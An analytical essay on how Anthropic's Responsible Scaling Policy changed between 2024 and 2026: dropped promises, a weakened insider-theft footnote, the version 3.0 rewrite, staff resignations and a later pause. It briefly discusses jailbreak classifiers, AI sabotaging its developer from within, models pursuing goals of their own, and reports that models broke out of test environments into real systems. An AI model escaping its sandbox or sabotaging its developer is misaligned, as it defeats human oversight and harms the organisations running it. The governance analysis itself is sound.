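A year of testing ASL-2 models would not have taught Anthropic much about whether to lower its safeguards when a competitor behaved badly, as the escape clause allows, or whether to save money for a pause. Commercial pressure is a more natural explanation for those changes, although Anthropic gave no reason for them and nothing public shows who proposed them. Experience and commercial pressure could both explain the change to the autonomy trigger. The company may have learned that the old level was too low, but it also removed a requirement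 that its next models might have had to meet.

Departures do not explain any of these changes well. Anthropic said it was already working on the revision on 20 May 2024, eight days before Leike announced his move from OpenAI, so the recruits did not start it. Their arrival also did not prevent the loosening, even though Leike had been at the company for more than four months when version 2.0 took effect. They may have made the final text stricter than it would otherwise have been.

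The change of Responsible Scaling Officer does not supply the missing evidence that staff changes explain the revision, since Anthropic announced it in the same post as the finished policy. The new policy may well have prompted the handover, because it gave the officer a much larger job.

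## Did the two revisions of spring 2025 weaken the policy?

Both revisions removed something Anthropic had promised. Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance, but also tightened some rules for more advanced models. Version 2.2, on 14 May, narrowed the protection against theft by insiders and changed nothing else. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3 safeguards.

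A change of Responsible Scaling Officer cannot explain either revision. Kaplan had held the post since version 2.0, and Anthropic announced no handover between then and version 2.2. Anthropic's online log of policy changes lists none either, although it also omits the 2024 handover. Ryan Greenblatt, who criticised version 2.2 in May 2025, expected the policy's more subjective judgements to depend on what Kaplan and Amodei found reasonable. Under the published procedure, Kaplan and Amodei would have proposed both revisions to the board.

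### The new thresholds in version 2.1

Version 2.0 had one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which covered help for people with basic technical training. Version 2.1 renamed it CBRN-3 and added CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Under Anthropic's definition, a model reaches CBRN-4 if it lets a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

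The revision also split the AI research threshold in two. Under version 2.0, a model could reach the threshold either by replacing a junior researcher or by dramatically accelerating AI progress.

| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 security and deployment |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme | Probably ASL-4 security and deployment, not yet described |
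| AI R&D-4 | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerates AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case too |

The numbering is confusing because AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security and AI R&D-5 requires ASL-4. An Anthropic employee who defended the policy online listed AI R&D-4 among the company's ASL-4 thresholds.

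Version 2.1 strengthened the policy by turning two of version 2.0's expectations into firm requirements. It required a written case about the model's goals at AI R&D-4 and made protection against theft by states a minimum at AI R&D-5. However, Anthropic no longer expected to protect a model from states just because it could replace a junior researcher. Such a model could be extremely valuable to a government, and under version 2.1 its weights might have no more protection than Anthropic needs against criminals. AI R&D-4 also does not require the ASL-3 deployment measures, so a model that crossed only that threshold would need no extra protection against misuse.

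The stricter rules placed little burden on Anthropic in March 2025, when its models were well short of both AI research thresholds. But by February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold.

### The promise to define the next level

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including warning tests for it, before training an ASL-3 model. Version 2.0 made this promise less clear, and in the changelog at the end of version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the promise. The company would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

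Anthropic said it dropped the promise because dangerous abilities don't all develop at the same rate. A model might become very good at AI research while remaining poor at biology, and it would then be unclear whether to call it "an ASL-4 model". This is a fair criticism of the 2023 design, but it does not justify dropping the promise altogether. Anthropic could have promised to define the tests for CBRN-4 before training a model past CBRN-3, and made a similar promise for AI research.

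Version 2.1 does keep a later deadline, which requires Anthropic to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trains or deploys a model that reaches it. To meet that deadline, the company has to know when a model is getting close to the threshold, and the old promise would have made it write the tests for that early. The change counts as a weakening by the definition used here, because Anthropic could now train a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards without having defined the next set of tests.

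### Whether Anthropic disclosed the change

The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out the dropped promise on 22 May, the day Anthropic released Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company was treating the model as ASL-3 although its current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. Anthropic had still announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards.

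A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that ASLs had referred to sets of safeguards since October 2024. After publication, Anthropic added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this reply to the article but pointed out that the 2023 promise had also covered warning tests, which the current policy did not contain.

Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had defined the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 capability thresholds, and it tested Opus 4 for more advanced abilities before releasing it. But the company had promised to commit to particular tests in advance. If it chooses the tests after it starts seeing what a model can do, outsiders have less reason to trust a reassuring result. Anthropic also had yet to specify most of the ASL-4 safeguards.

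A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its 2023 promise. The company had adopted ASL-3 as a precaution, without concluding that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But it had withdrawn the promise 52 days before releasing the model, so it did not breach the policy then in force, whatever the model's true abilities were.

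Lovely also complained that Anthropic had made the change without public scrutiny. The article at first overlooked a document, linked from Anthropic's version history, that discussed the change, and Lovely later corrected this. Anthropic had disclosed the decision plainly from the start in the version 2.1 changelog, but was much less clear in the summary on its website. It described "minor updates" there and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider its thresholds, but not the promise that this commitment replaced. Someone who read only the web page would have thought Anthropic had added a commitment.

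*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a later forum post, repeats the charge that Anthropic weakened the policy without openly admitting it. The post applies the charge to three changes: the dropped planning for pauses, the changed promise about the next level and the weaker protection against insiders. The charge fits the dropped planning best, since the 2024 changelog did not mention the promise to manage the company's finances for a pause. It fits the insider change worst, because Anthropic described that change both on its website and in the policy.

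When Lovely asked what a commitment is worth if the company can withdraw it so easily, the spokesperson objected that Anthropic has a defined process for changes. That process rules out casual edits, but it did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing this commitment.

### The insider footnote

Version 2.2 changed a footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets out whom Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing model weights.

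| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will guard against | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| It does not have to guard against | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| What makes an insider sophisticated | Not defined | Having lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or being able to request temporary access |
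| When it will improve these protections | While preparing for ASL-4 | While preparing for higher security levels |

"Sophisticated" normally refers to skill, but Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders by their access to the model weights. Even a careless researcher therefore counts as sophisticated if they can request an hour's access, while a skilled hacker in the sales department who cannot get near the weights is a basic insider.

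The old footnote excluded only the rare employee who was both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Anthropic was therefore supposed to be well protected against a researcher with access who decided to sell the weights to a criminal gang, but version 2.2 dropped that requirement. The company still had to guard against employees without access, who would find the weights much harder to steal.

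How much this matters depends partly on how many people have access. Anthropic said that a "relatively small number" of employees might be capable of theft. Greenblatt was not convinced, because the policy did not explain which systems "process" weights. He thought the group might include a large share of the technical staff if it covered everyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface.

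He also worried about outside attackers, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic still had to be highly protected against organised criminals, and many of the controls that stop a criminal using a researcher's account would also stop the researcher. Some would not, such as a physical security key, which can stop a hacker who has stolen a password but not the researcher who owns the key.

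Greenblatt also noticed a drawback for employees, who can judge Anthropic's security by asking how easily they could steal the model weights. Once the standard no longer covered people with access, an employee's being able to steal the weights easily was no longer evidence that Anthropic was breaking its policy. Staff worried about security would have found it harder to show that something was wrong.

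### Whether the threats depend on theft

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that insider theft was not central to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. At CBRN-3, the company feared that many people would get hold of an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably, than through theft. At AI R&D-4, the main danger was that an AI system would sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft.

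The argument about weapons is reasonable but incomplete. Anyone can try to jailbreak a public model, while only a few employees could steal its weights. But Greenblatt pointed out that people might steal a model for its commercial value and that it could then spread widely. Anthropic's own *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that stolen weights would let attackers run the model without monitoring or safeguards, giving them the long, unrestricted access that its weapons scenarios involve.

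The argument about AI research is weaker. Greenblatt thought that hostile or less careful developers could steal such a model and use it to speed up their own work. And if the dangers at AI R&D-4 do not depend on theft, it is odd that the only ASL standard Anthropic requires at that threshold is one against theft.

ASL-3 security also remains the required standard until a model reaches the next thresholds. Greenblatt estimated that under this policy, Anthropic might not need ASL-4 security until AI was speeding up AI research about fivefold, whereas he would have required it at AI R&D-4. He had some sympathy for the looser standard when only CBRN-3 was at issue, and did not think slightly weaker security for Opus 4 was a grave danger in itself. He also thought other AI companies' commitments were worse.

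### What Anthropic put in place

Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's previous leading model, on some tests related to biological weapons. Outside testers reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know the model was dangerous, only that "we can't rule it out".

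Anthropic called the decision precautionary, but it was not entirely voluntary, because the policy put the burden of proof on the company. The wording of the ASL-3 standard therefore mattered for this release.

The new deployment safeguards targeted universal jailbreaks. Their main component was the input and output classifiers, separate language models that block dangerous material as it appears. Anthropic sorted possible requests into prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They were not designed to block isolated facts such as the chemical formula of sarin, because a would-be attacker needs help with a long series of difficult steps.

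Anthropic backed up the classifiers with slower, more accurate monitoring after the fact, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and firms that watched public forums and black markets for new ones. It aimed to patch new jailbreaks within days or weeks. Its testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company said it knew how to fix.

For security, the company added more than 100 controls, several of which would get in an insider's way:

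- **Two-party control.** Anyone who needed access to model weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expired automatically.
- **Limits on outgoing data.** Anthropic restricted how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, for example, copying them would take more than 11 days.
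- **Approved software only.** Company devices blocked programs that Anthropic had not authorised.
- **Stricter review of code.** Changes to the most sensitive code needed extra checks and a verified author.

The data limits were the most unusual of these measures and the least finished. Anthropic called them preliminary and expected to tighten them "over time" until a thief would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed.

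The company also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, down from about 8% a year earlier and just inside the policy's expected range. Anthropic was growing quickly, so it may still have employed more security staff than before.

Opus 4 was almost certainly better protected on 22 May than any earlier Claude model, including against insiders. A researcher who wanted to steal the weights now had to deceive or recruit a colleague and then move a very large file past the new limits. The weaker footnote left these measures in place, but they were Anthropic's choices about how to meet the standard, and it reserved the right to change them. If it later relaxed two-party control, employees could no longer object that the policy required strong protection against people with access.

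### Eight days before the release

Greenblatt welcomed the new safeguards but objected that Anthropic had lowered its security standard just before having to meet it. He also suspected that the company might have broken its policy before changing it. The ASL-3 standard applied as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic had reached that point with Opus 4 before 14 May, and its security met the standard only as amended by the new footnote, it had fallen short of the old standard.

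Greenblatt acknowledged innocent possibilities. Anthropic might have met the old standard for a while with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. A late security review might have revealed a gap, which the company covered until it changed the rule. It might also have decided about the model only after 14 May, but that would have left at most eight days before the release. No public evidence shows which of these happened, and Greenblatt did not claim to know. He complained more broadly that outsiders had to take the company's word for it.

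Anthropic had known for some time that the ASL-3 standard would probably apply. After releasing Sonnet 3.7 earlier that year, it decided to put stronger protections on its next leading model whether or not tests showed they were necessary. In October 2024 it had also published non-binding plans for ASL-3, which included removing employees' lasting, high-level access to model weights. If it had fully done so, the new footnote's first excluded group, people with lasting access, would have been very small. The footnote would still have excluded anyone who could request temporary access.

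### Who counts as an insider

Six months later, the new footnote caused a second dispute. In November 2025, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* that Anthropic's security could be no better than that of the firms running its models. Claude's weights were on machines in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. The policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage, but a team at one of those companies could get physical access to the machines with an executive's backing.

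Jason Clinton, whom Habryka described as Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in all of these environments and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May revision addressed the concern. Karnofsky agreed that the scenario was outside the policy's scope, because he counted anyone with authorised access at a partner company as an insider.

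The policy's wording fits Habryka's reading better than Karnofsky's. In version 2.2, Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", listed corporate espionage teams separately, and covered partners' data centres in a different requirement. Karnofsky found support for his reading in a US government definition of insider threats, but conceded that it might be idiosyncratic.

Habryka had expected the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people. He estimated that including everyone with access to the relevant machines at partner companies would raise this to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky replied that he meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, most of whom worked at Anthropic. This narrower exclusion kept other data-centre staff within the policy's scope, so Anthropic had to be able to stop them.

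People also disagreed about whether it could. One commenter said Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had checked this. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections. He thought there was only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within the next year. He did not regard Anthropic's choice as especially reckless, and his main concern was whether the RSP meant anything.

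Karnofsky also said he was not sure why the footnote referred to access to systems rather than to weights, "even after asking around", although he was already working on the policy when Anthropic wrote it. The reason for the rule was hard to recover after only six months, even though Anthropic had kept its RSO and its main policy designer. This weakens one argument for the departure explanation, which is that companies forget the reasons for their rules when people leave.

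### Which explanation the timing favours

Safety staff departures do little to explain either revision, since Schulman is not known to have defended the old footnote or the promise about the next level.

Version 2.1 fits the idea that Anthropic was correcting a first draft. Once ASLs referred only to safeguards, a promise about "ASL-3 models" no longer made much sense, and Anthropic tightened other rules in the same revision. Critics can point out that the stricter rules applied to future models, while the dropped promise was about to apply to Opus 4. But the promise would probably not have been very hard to keep, because Anthropic already had the higher thresholds and was about to test Opus 4 for more advanced abilities. It could have written those tests into the policy. Anthropic may have dropped the promise partly for convenience, but there is no sign that keeping it would have delayed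 the release.

The timing of version 2.2 favours the explanation that Anthropic relaxes rules when they become burdensome. The revision loosened one requirement, tightened nothing and came just before that requirement took effect for a major product. The reasons Anthropic gave were also not obviously new. Anthropic had already identified both dangers, weapons and automated AI research, in October 2024, when it rewrote the same security standard and chose to guard against most insiders.

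Preparing for ASL-3 may have made the company think harder about those dangers and realise that the old footnote required too much. However, when it activated the safeguards, Anthropic promised to keep improving its protection against "more sophisticated insider threats". That suggests it still wanted the protection it had just stopped requiring, and had not managed to build it in time. Alternatively, it may have wanted that protection only for later models. Knowing when Anthropic decided that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4 would help to settle the matter, but the company gave no date in its announcement.

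## The 2026 rewrite and the resignations around it

Nine months after changing the insider footnote, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the implied promise to pause when safeguards fell behind. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research, had resigned on 9 February, and other staff left around the same time. No other revision followed a safety leader's departure so closely. But Anthropic had been working towards the rewrite for about a year when Sharma left.

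### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

Earlier versions of the policy matched each dangerous ability with safeguards that Anthropic itself had to put in place. The main table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has one column for what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another for what every leading developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low. The industry-wide column is much more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following it alone.

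| Provision | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model whose safeguards are not ready | Anthropic must not train or deploy it | No general duty to wait | Weaker |
| Theft of model weights by states | Protection required once a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress | Protection recommended for the whole industry | Weaker |
| Written case about a model's own goals | Required once a model could replace a junior researcher | Recommended, at a higher threshold for AI research | Weaker |
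| Help with novel biological weapons | Probably ASL-4 safeguards | At least ASL-3 safeguards, covering more uses | Weaker |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered | Weaker |
| Help for novices with biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better | Same |
| Public reporting | Summaries when Anthropic deploys a model | Risk Reports every three to six months | Stronger |
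| Going ahead because competitors are also dangerous | The board can relax the rules after consulting the LTBT | The board and the LTBT must both approve | Stronger |
| Outside review | Anthropic seeks comments from experts | A full published review in a few cases | Stronger |

The most important commitment lost in the rewrite is the duty to wait, to which version 2.2 allowed only one exception, an escape clause about careless competitors. GovAI points out that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet its remaining unilateral commitments.

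In the 2026 rewrite, security against state-level attackers became a recommendation. Anthropic thinks a developer with a model that can automate AI research should have roughly Security Level 4 on RAND's scale, which GovAI describes as protection against theft by such attackers. Anthropic itself plans to fund "moonshot" research projects that might eventually produce this level of security.

The recommendations go further on insider threats than any earlier version. A developer at that threshold should be able to show that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic lists chief executives among the people these controls should restrain. In May 2025, it had excluded insiders with access to the weights from its own security standard.

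Anthropic also removed the policy's references to cyberattacks without explaining why. GovAI suggests that the company may have come to think cyberattacks, like nuclear and radiological risks, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The omission looked worse that summer, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

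Anthropic kept the existing ASL-3 safeguards, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous reporting channel, the limits on non-disparagement agreements and the yearly outside check on procedures. It gave up promises about safeguards it had not yet built.

### Risk Reports and the roadmap

Anthropic replaced the old requirements partly with two new kinds of public document. One, the Risk Report, covers all the models Anthropic has released and any internal models that could pose significant additional risks. The report must include any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic has to estimate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

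If the company decides that industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because competitors pose similar dangers, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison with competitors plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report. This gives the trust a veto it did not have under version 2.2. However, the policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison played a major role. The chief executive and the RSO approve every report first, so they probably make that judgement first.

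The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. One goal is to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, misbehaving insiders and suspicious training data. Another is for Anthropic's testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its public reward programme combined.

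These goals are not binding, and Anthropic promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot meet it. Karnofsky, who led the drafting, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews would still give staff a strong reason to meet them. He acknowledged that people inside the company had debated whether the roadmap would be as powerful as the threat of a delay, and that nothing in the policy forces the roadmap or the reports to be good. He is relying on outsiders to compare companies' reports and put pressure on companies that do poor work.

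### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Version 3.0 replaced the escape clause with three commitments that depend on competitors. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay as needed until it can do so or no longer has a significant lead.
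- **Competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of its own, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to do as well, but need not delay.

If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, neither duty to delay applies. Anthropic worried about this situation when it rewrote the policy, and it is a likely one. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

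GovAI also noticed that the starting point had changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not have equivalent ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows how careful the competitors are, because the weaker safeguards then stay in place instead of the strict ones. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

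### Why GovAI's authors warmed to the change

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked the rewrite at first. They feared that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied it, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause.

They saw three options. Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause when necessary, falling behind other developers. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer something in return. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about real constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

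They also thought the new documents were valuable. No other leading AI company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, and few outsiders knew much about models that companies used only internally. The roadmap set concrete near-term goals, whereas Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards it was supposed to be working towards.

Anthropic's fourth option was to drop only the promises it could not keep and add more that it could. Williams and Freund suggested several, such as minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals, and board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. These would have demanded little of Anthropic and would not have let a competitor take the lead, so the collective-action problem does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

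Anthropic also faces the temptation to play down its own contribution to risk, even though it dropped the pause. It can still justify a dangerous release by pointing to competitors, but it now has to do so openly and with the trust's approval.

Williams and Freund also had reservations about Anthropic setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact, which they compared to grading its own homework. They thought a report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release would alarm people less than a pause would. They also worried that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks might copy the retreat without adopting the reports.

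Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent", although he agreed that ending the experiment was better than pretending it worked. He overstated the point, because Anthropic still promises to publish reports, maintain the ASL-3 safeguards and get the trust's approval. But outside the scenarios about competitors, none of those promises requires Anthropic to wait until a new model is safe enough.

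### Whether Sharma's resignation explains the rewrite

Sharma led a safety team and left while Anthropic was finishing the new policy, so the timing fits the idea that departures explain the rewrite. According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), Sharma was worried about AI advances and bioterrorism, among other risks, and said the safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most".

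Sharma made no claim about the RSP in the remarks Semafor quoted, and did not say where the pressures came from. They could have come from the planned rewrite, a rushed release or the everyday compromises of a commercial company. They could even have come from the old policy, since Karnofsky complained that it pressured staff to find models safe.

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, a year before Sharma left, and wished it had happened much faster.

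He had also considered keeping the old policy in force and holding the new one back until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He rejected this because staff would have had two incompatible plans, and managers would have had to tell them loudly and clearly to ignore the official plan.

By the time Anthropic published version 3.0, it had written a roadmap and a first Risk Report, and the change had to go through the usual approval procedure. Anthropic could hardly have done all this in the 15 days between Sharma's departure and publication, so the departure did not start the rewrite.

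Sharma's resignation might still have removed an opponent at the last moment. But Karnofsky called the move away from implied pauses the biggest change in version 3.0, and Anthropic is unlikely to have added it in the final two weeks of a year's work. The provisions closest to Sharma's job also changed least. Safeguards research mainly concerns protection against misuse, and Anthropic kept its existing measures against people seeking biological weapons. The policy weakened most clearly on pausing and on security against states. If policies weaken where they lose their defenders, we would expect the protections against misuse to have weakened more than these.

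The planned rewrite may instead have contributed to the resignation, since the head of a safety team probably knew about it in advance. Sharma's public statements do not settle the question.

### Four updates in just over three months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and a comparison with version 3.0 show that some changes tightened the policy and others loosened it.

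| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Redefines the AI research threshold, changes the use of internal feedback, and mentions pauses outside the competitor scenarios | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2 (29 April) | Gives the LTBT new powers over outside reviews | Stronger |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Redefines the AI research threshold again, shares unredacted reports with fewer staff, and requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mixed |

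Version 3.2 made the clearest improvement. Version 3.0 guaranteed an outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had redacted it so heavily that readers could not judge the conclusions. Under version 3.2, the trust can request a review of any Risk Report, though the review may be private. The trust must also approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it. Reviewers cannot stop a release. The trust also gets regular briefings, which partly restore the quarterly reports it lost in 2024.

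In version 3.0, the weapons threshold covered significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Version 3.3 tightened it by including weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, but loosened it by requiring that the model be able to replace a type of specialist with perhaps a few hundred members worldwide. Anthropic's test is whether a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model to design and deploy a weapon without recruiting such a specialist.

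Version 3.4 reduced the number of staff who could check Anthropic's work. Under version 3.0, all employees with regular clearance could read the final Risk Reports without redactions. Anthropic now has to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. The company said some information was too sensitive to share widely, especially as the company grew.

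That is a reasonable concern, but Anthropic relies on employees to speak up if the public version hides too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the full version. This weakens internal oversight much as losing informed staff would.

Anthropic also narrowed which internal models it must report on. Under version 3.0, any danger in the policy's main table, including biological weapons, could make an internal model subject to reporting. By version 3.4, only risks from automated research or from models pursuing harmful goals of their own could do so. This may make little difference while only employees can use the model, but it weakens the policy by the definition used here. Anthropic did not describe the change explicitly in the changelog.

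### The moving threshold for AI research

Anthropic has had the most trouble defining when a model is dangerously good at AI research. That definition also determines which models count as highly capable, and therefore when both duties to delay can apply and when a heavily redacted report needs an outside review.

| Version | Models that reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2, lower threshold | Can fully automate the work of one entry-level, remote researcher |
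| 2.1 and 2.2, higher threshold | Can dramatically accelerate AI progress |
| 3.0 | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.4 | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress |

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the lower threshold just as it was struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. This timing supports the critics who think the company relaxes rules when they are about to apply. But reaching the threshold would not have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had the required security and would only have had to add the written case about the model's goals.

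The current test for a doubling is met only if Anthropic observes or expects a pace that is twice what it would otherwise have predicted and twice the fastest it recorded over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold a year, the combined gain is ninefold a year, and a doubled pace would give 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace.

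Version 3.4 also clarified that AI does not reach the threshold if it only prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, because threefold growth takes two years to produce a ninefold gain. Anthropic would still not count this, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and the overall pace has not risen.

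This definition is coherent, but a model could do most of Anthropic's research without meeting it, as long as the model did not replace the entire staff or speed up overall progress. The company acknowledges that earlier or easier thresholds might be sensible, but has not added any.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic said it might soon meet even the current threshold. METR, which had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR's researchers thought AI caused much of the speedup.

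METR's estimate measures something narrower than the doubling in version 3.4, though the two sound similar. It covers well-specified tasks, which are only part of a model's abilities, and the comparison is with the previous year rather than with a period before AI contributed much to research. The threshold can still be met under the redefinitions, but they leave the company a lot of room to decide when that has happened.

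### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026, two months after version 3.4, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani. He had worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

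Anthropic did not revise the RSP in the roughly 12 weeks after Coxon's announcement, and version 3.4 was still current on 2 December. This is only mild evidence against the claim that policies weaken whenever safety staff leave, because 12 weeks is a short time and Coxon did not lead a safety team. Also, his complaint was about the race to build self-improving AI, which the company could continue or abandon without changing the policy.

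Two safety leaders who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of Coxon's warning. Hubinger, who led alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who led the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that employees with more seniority were more concerned. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at Anthropic, had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

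Both the safety leaders who stayed and the staff who signed the letter spoke up, so fear of doing so does not explain why the pause commitment stayed out of the policy. They may have thought changing the RSP would achieve less than regulation or a change in the company's behaviour.

Nolan later reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they thought the company had pushed the industry closer to self-improving AI. These researchers may not all have worked at Anthropic, so the report does not show how many safety leaders left.

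### A pause that the policy did not require

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down. The company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The pause would last until Anthropic had better internal systems for flagging harmful activity (Crossmap News, *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models*, 2026).

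Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if progress was too slow. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

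Version 1.0 could have required Anthropic to pause training over weight security, among other reasons. The current policy has no such requirement outside the competitor scenarios, and Amodei did not claim that any of those applied. He described the company's actions as "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The closest wording in the RSP dates from version 3.1, in which Anthropic said it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

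When the rewrite came out, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of a policy like the RSP. Nine months later Anthropic slowed down unilaterally, but not because the RSP required it. Some of the leaders who had removed the duty to pause were still in charge. The policy's wording is therefore a poor guide to how cautiously the company will behave at any given time.

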